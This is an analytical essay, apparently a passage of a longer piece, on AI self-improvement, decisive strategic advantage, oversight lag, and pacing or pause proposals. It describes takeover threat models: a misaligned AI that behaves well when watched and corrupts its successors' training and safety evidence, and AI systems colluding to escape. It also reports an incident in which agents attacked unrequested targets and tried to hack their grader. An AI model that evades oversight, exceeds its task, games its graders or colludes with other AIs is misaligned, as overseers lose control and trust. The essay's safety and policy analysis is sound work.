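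Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise two further problems. Poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon, and the threat of attack might fail to deter, since a project that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one that a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mistaken attacks are a danger, but think any race to superintelligence carries that danger, with or without a policy of deterrence. On the second problem, they argue that even if a rival doesn't give up, sabotage can slow its project down or push it towards less dangerous methods.

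Better security could make the standoff more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. A leader that locks down its laboratories to keep its discoveries from spreading may therefore leave its rivals with no way to stop it except a missile attack.

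An embargo would hurt small countries most. Kokotajlo argued that a small country could outgrow the world, but he set embargoes aside and was unsure how much industry and raw material the country would need to get started. A large country is harder to blockade but could face a coalition. As long as it produces less than half of world output, the others can outgrow it by trading with one another and sharing AI, but they would have to organize this before AI pushed the leader's share past half. Pimpale likewise thinks that attempts to disrupt a leader's AI can succeed only if they come early, because once the gap is large, the leader has already trained the systems that matter.

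Negotiation has a similar problem. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that benefits only its rivals. Aschenbrenner suggested waiting until it was clear that the United States would win, then offering China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. He hoped this would prevent a last desperate attack. But those countries would have to accept the promise when they could no longer enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

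A company also has to worry about its own government, which can send inspectors, seize its chips or forbid a sale without crossing a border or risking a war. A foreign state that bombed the company's data centres would be attacking the country they stand in. A company with its government's support is therefore much safer from foreign attack than one acting alone, but it may no longer control the lead.

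### How long a lead must last

The leader has to make its advantage decisive before its closest rival catches up and before anyone stops it. A longer research lead gives it more time before the rival catches up, but not necessarily before someone intervenes. Suppose a project is two years ahead and needs a year to build weapons that would put it out of danger. If a rival discovers the plan after six months and disables the data centres a month later, the project fails with 17 months of its lead left. A project with a four-month lead could succeed if it needed only three months and nobody understood what it was doing until the fourth month.

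On the economic route, the time needed depends mostly on how fast factories and robots can multiply. Turning $1 trillion of capital into more than $400 trillion takes almost nine doublings, which is almost nine years if capital doubles annually, nine months if it doubles monthly, and about two months if it doubles weekly. With monthly doubling, a company with a seven-month lead, the average American lead over Chinese models, would reach $128 trillion, about a third of what the rest of the world has now. Its purchases of land, metals and machinery would also have been too large for any government to miss.

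The lead needed for a military takeover depends more on the opponent. Against a state without nuclear weapons, a modest lead in drones or cyberattacks might be enough if the leader already had the forces to use it. Against a nuclear power, the leader would probably need years to build satellites and interceptors, unless it found a way to disable the other side's command networks and was confident enough in it to risk retaliation against its own cities. A takeover from within might need the shortest lead, because much of the preparation can look like ordinary business. Judges, officials, soldiers and competing companies would then have to react in time to stop it.

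How quickly they or foreign states could respond depends partly on what they have arranged beforehand. Allies that have already agreed on when to cut off a project's access to chips might do it within days. If they start negotiating only after they notice the project's lead, a takeoff lasting several months could be over before they agree.

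## Which version of the claim matters for safety

Allies who cut off a project's chips in time can stop it from gaining a decisive lead, but self-improvement could still end badly without one. Of the four dangers Ord lists, only the widening gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind depends on anyone's lead. Another is that AI capabilities might grow faster than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond. A third is that a single misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might deliberately corrupt every later AI it helps to build. Finally, if each release is a much larger jump than the last, people lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

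Four possible disasters make quite different demands on self-improvement:

| Danger | Local | Fast relative to rivals | Fast relative to overseers | Instantaneous | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AI takes over from the leading project | Usually | Yes, unless the lead is already long | Yes, unless the AI can hide its aims | No | No, but secret improvement must be cheap enough to hide |
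| A small group of people seizes power | Control must be; improvement need not be | Yes for a company, not always for a government | Yes, unless the group controls the overseers | No | No; high cost can help the group |
| Many AI systems escape control together | No | No | No, but the escape must outpace their reaction | No | No, but cheap AI is harder to contain |
| Progress outruns testing and oversight | No | No | Yes | No, but very short cycles defeat some safeguards | No, but cheap progress is harder to track |

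### What each danger requires

To take over, a misaligned AI inside the leading project would have to get past its developer and then overcome everyone else. Rivals with AI almost as good could fight back, so a takeover by one AI usually requires gains that stay local and come faster than rivals can copy them. However, a lead of several years could make up for slow progress.

Such an AI might evade its developer's oversight without improving quickly, if it behaves well whenever anyone is checking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. An AI that did this could wait years for a good moment to act.

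To seize power, a small group needs AI that its opponents can't match, but that AI could come from several companies. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that leading AI companies all based in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalize them. A president who did so would also command the army, and equally good AI in China would do little to help the president's opponents at home. A company's executives start with no army and would need a lead over other companies. Either group would have to act before courts, legislators and its own staff could stop it, unless it already controlled them.

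Many AI systems could escape control even if none of them were far ahead. In the comments on his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to defect and form a coalition, much as people launch a coup. If six companies had equally capable systems, any five might be able to stop the sixth, but nobody could rely on that if all six had the same flaw. Diffusion makes a shared flaw more likely, because companies that copy one another's training methods also copy the mistakes. People could also lose control even if self-improvement took decades. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that accumulated dependence on AI could lead to a permanent loss of control without a single decisive incident.

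Something like a joint escape happened on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

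The incident depended on slow overseers, not on OpenAI being ahead of its rivals. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. But the agents all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate.

### Why overseers can fall behind when nobody leads

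To outrun testing and oversight, AI progress only has to be fast relative to the people who do that work, whether they are at the company, a government or an independent organization. Unlike rival developers, these people don't get faster just because the whole industry does.

Suppose five companies each finish a new generation of AI every month and stay within two weeks of one another. If it takes three months to test a generation properly, the testers finish with the March systems when the June systems are already running. No company has much of a lead, but all five are building systems faster than testers can properly check them. Now suppose that one company is three years ahead of everyone else but takes two years over each generation. Its rivals are unlikely to catch up soon, but its testers have plenty of time.

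A close race also gives companies a reason to test less. A company two weeks ahead that waits for a three-month test will fall behind, while one a year ahead can wait and still be first.

Time alone may not be enough for overseers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people might drop out of the loop because the judgments become too complex, as well as because the process is too fast. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque program that labels the defendant "high-risk". Overruling a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor would be much harder. A reviewer with three months to decide might still approve whatever the AI recommends.

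In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to address this problem. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. In Ord's terms, this would set a minimum generation time.

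Even with such a floor, capability can grow enormously. A 90-day wait permits up to four generations a year, enough to take capability from 1 to 1,806 in the stepped model described earlier. Overseers would have time to examine each new system, but it might be far more capable than the last one they understood. Ord mentions a rule that would directly limit how much capability may increase each month. To enforce it, regulators would need a measure of capability that they trusted and that companies couldn't game.

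### Why instantaneous and costless are still the wrong tests

Anthropic's policy defines when automated research becomes dangerous enough to call for much stronger safeguards. A company reaches that point if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would raise the annual gain to 81-fold, though this progress would still take time and money.

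All four disasters can happen at that pace and cost. A misaligned AI can keep improving if its developer is willing to pay for it. A group that wants power may even benefit from high costs, since they keep competitors out. Many systems can fail together even after companies have spent trillions of dollars on them, and oversight fails whenever each generation arrives before testers have finished with an earlier one.

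Lower costs and shorter cycles would still change which safeguards work, because they affect whether an AI can improve itself without attracting attention. If a substantial improvement takes a $10 billion training run, a misaligned AI can't carry one out in secret, and governments can find the projects worth watching by tracking chips. If the same improvement needs only a few hundred chips, an AI might use that much computing power without anyone noticing, and an escaped copy might make the improvement on rented machines.

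Cycle length has a similar effect. If a generation takes months, an inspector who discovers a breach of the waiting period can still stop the next training run. If it takes an afternoon, a dozen generations might pass before the inspector's next visit, so overseers would have to prevent the process from starting.

### Points of no return

After Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about slow takeoffs, he wrote that he thought less about decisive strategic advantage and more about points of no return. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he defines such a point as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI has political control of anything.

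He gives three examples:

- A project has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other projects will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy. They improve faster than safety methods do, and they make so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

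None of these requires a decisive lead. In the first, the leading project does everything right but still fails, because its lead is too short for it to find a solution or win anyone over. The second and third could happen with dozens of equal competitors. So even if no company is far ahead, that isn't evidence that there is plenty of time.

The idea has a weakness as a forecast, because the date depends on who is acting and what they can do. A company might lose its last chance to influence its rivals in March, while a government could still cut off their chips in September. A law that takes two years to pass may already be too late when an order to chipmakers would still work. Kokotajlo also accepts that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may have begun. For planning, though, knowing when a particular measure stops working is more useful than knowing when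 an AI might take over.

### Spending a lead on caution

If one project is well ahead, a few people's decisions matter a great deal. Outsiders can do the most good by improving that project's safety research, protecting it from theft and preventing any individual from misusing its systems. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can automate research, companies restrict how employees, including the chief executive, use it internally.

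A leader can also use some of its lead for caution. Suppose its capability doubles every month and a follower on the same path is six months behind, so the leader is 64 times as capable. If the leader stops for four months to test and improve its system, it is still two months ahead and four times as capable. How long it can stop without losing its lead depends on the catch-up time, which is shorter than the lag in some of Gan's examples and longer in others.

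Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this Plan C in *AI 2040*, a set of policy recommendations they published as a scenario in 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies are about six months ahead of China, so the United States could slow down by a few months and stay in front. Under Plan B, the United States would also hold China back through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes. Plan D is to race as fast as possible.

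People may not be able to solve a hard safety problem in a few months. The leader could also use its AI for safety research, and the AI might do years' worth of work in that time. Conitzer objects that if AI takes over safety research completely, the last safety work people do will be building that AI, so they would have to get it right before they understood the problem.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current version of the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

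This is a reasonable argument about what one company can achieve. But it means that Anthropic promises least in a close race, when overseers are most likely to fall behind. The argument also assumes that the other companies would continue at the same speed without Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If followers learn from the leader's releases or speed up because they fear losing, a pause by the leader would slow them too.

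Anthropic later slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

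These steps were limited, and Diario TI notes that Amodei presented them as experiments, without making permanent commitments. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month. Google had released four since mid-October. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the six weeks made the next model safer.

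### Pacing many projects at once

If several projects are close together, one project's caution achieves much less, and rules that apply to all of them matter more. Amodei made this case in September 2026, two months before the training delay. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But he wrote that "an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the risk.

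He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because companies can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless somebody can check whether everyone is keeping to it.

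Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

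Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports that Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the idea as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Whether companies can agree depends partly on what they think they are risking. Conitzer models two players who each decide whether to start full self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both players. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

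When r is 3/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, starting gives 1/4 instead of 0, and if the other starts, starting gives −1/2 instead of −3/4. Both therefore start and get −1/2, though both would get 0 if they held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player would break an agreement to hold back unless it faced a penalty. When r rises to 3/2, even a selfish player does better by holding back.

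The result changes if the second player to start adds no further risk, perhaps because self-improvement is either always disastrous or always safe. With r still at 3/2, a player who expects the other to start does better by joining in, since that gives −1/2 instead of −3/2. But if each is confident that the other will hold back, neither has any reason to start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each might if the other is doing it anyway. In this case reliable inspection could be enough to sustain an agreement not to start, because neither player wants to break it while the other is keeping it.

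Fear of a decisive lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the risks add up, r is 3/2, and being the only player without self-improving AI lowers a player's payoff by a further 1. A player who expects its rival to start now gets −2 by starting too and −2.5 by holding back. Without that extra loss, neither player would have a reason to start. A belief that the winner will take everything can therefore start a race even if the belief is false.

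Inspection and penalties both need institutions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists the requirements for a joint pause, including a way to confirm that rivals have stopped, an agreed limit on speed and a body with the authority to call the pause. None of these existed when Anthropic raised the idea in June. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, thinks the American government could already make companies slow down with little preparation, but one of its readers objected that no law gives the government that power.

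Amodei's November essay asks Congress to give regulators such powers. They could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release, and the waiting period would be compulsory. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Some critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* think his proposal would still allow the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI.

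### When the leader is the danger

Helping a careful project stay ahead makes sense only if the project can be trusted with the power it might gain. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that automating AI research as fast as possible would be "a power grab" even if the resulting systems obeyed their makers perfectly. He ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control.

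Kokotajlo's recommendation, Plan A, would therefore deliberately prevent anyone from keeping a lead. The United States, China and other countries would put all newly made AI chips in data centres open to foreign inspectors, and anyone using those chips for research and training would have to publish everything they did. Companies in many countries could then catch up with the leaders. Researchers everywhere could study how developers trained each model, and courts and legislators could see what the most powerful systems were told to do. After the Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo put the chance of this plan at 18% and the chance of an all-out race at 20%.

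Spreading the technology creates a serious risk, because if the agreement collapsed, many projects would have the latest methods and far more chips than when it began. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make research about ten times as fast, so the race that followed would leave overseers much less time than the one the agreement had prevented. He proposes fitting the new data centres with switches that let either the United States or China destroy them. As a cruder safeguard, he suggests that the United States build its new centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

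Regulation can also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei has written at length about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from new competitors. Kokotajlo also worries about officials' power, since regulators may lack expertise, fall under a company's influence or punish firms the government dislikes. He thinks publishing the research would make such abuses easier to notice. But publication would also give the methods to everyone, including projects that inspectors haven't found.
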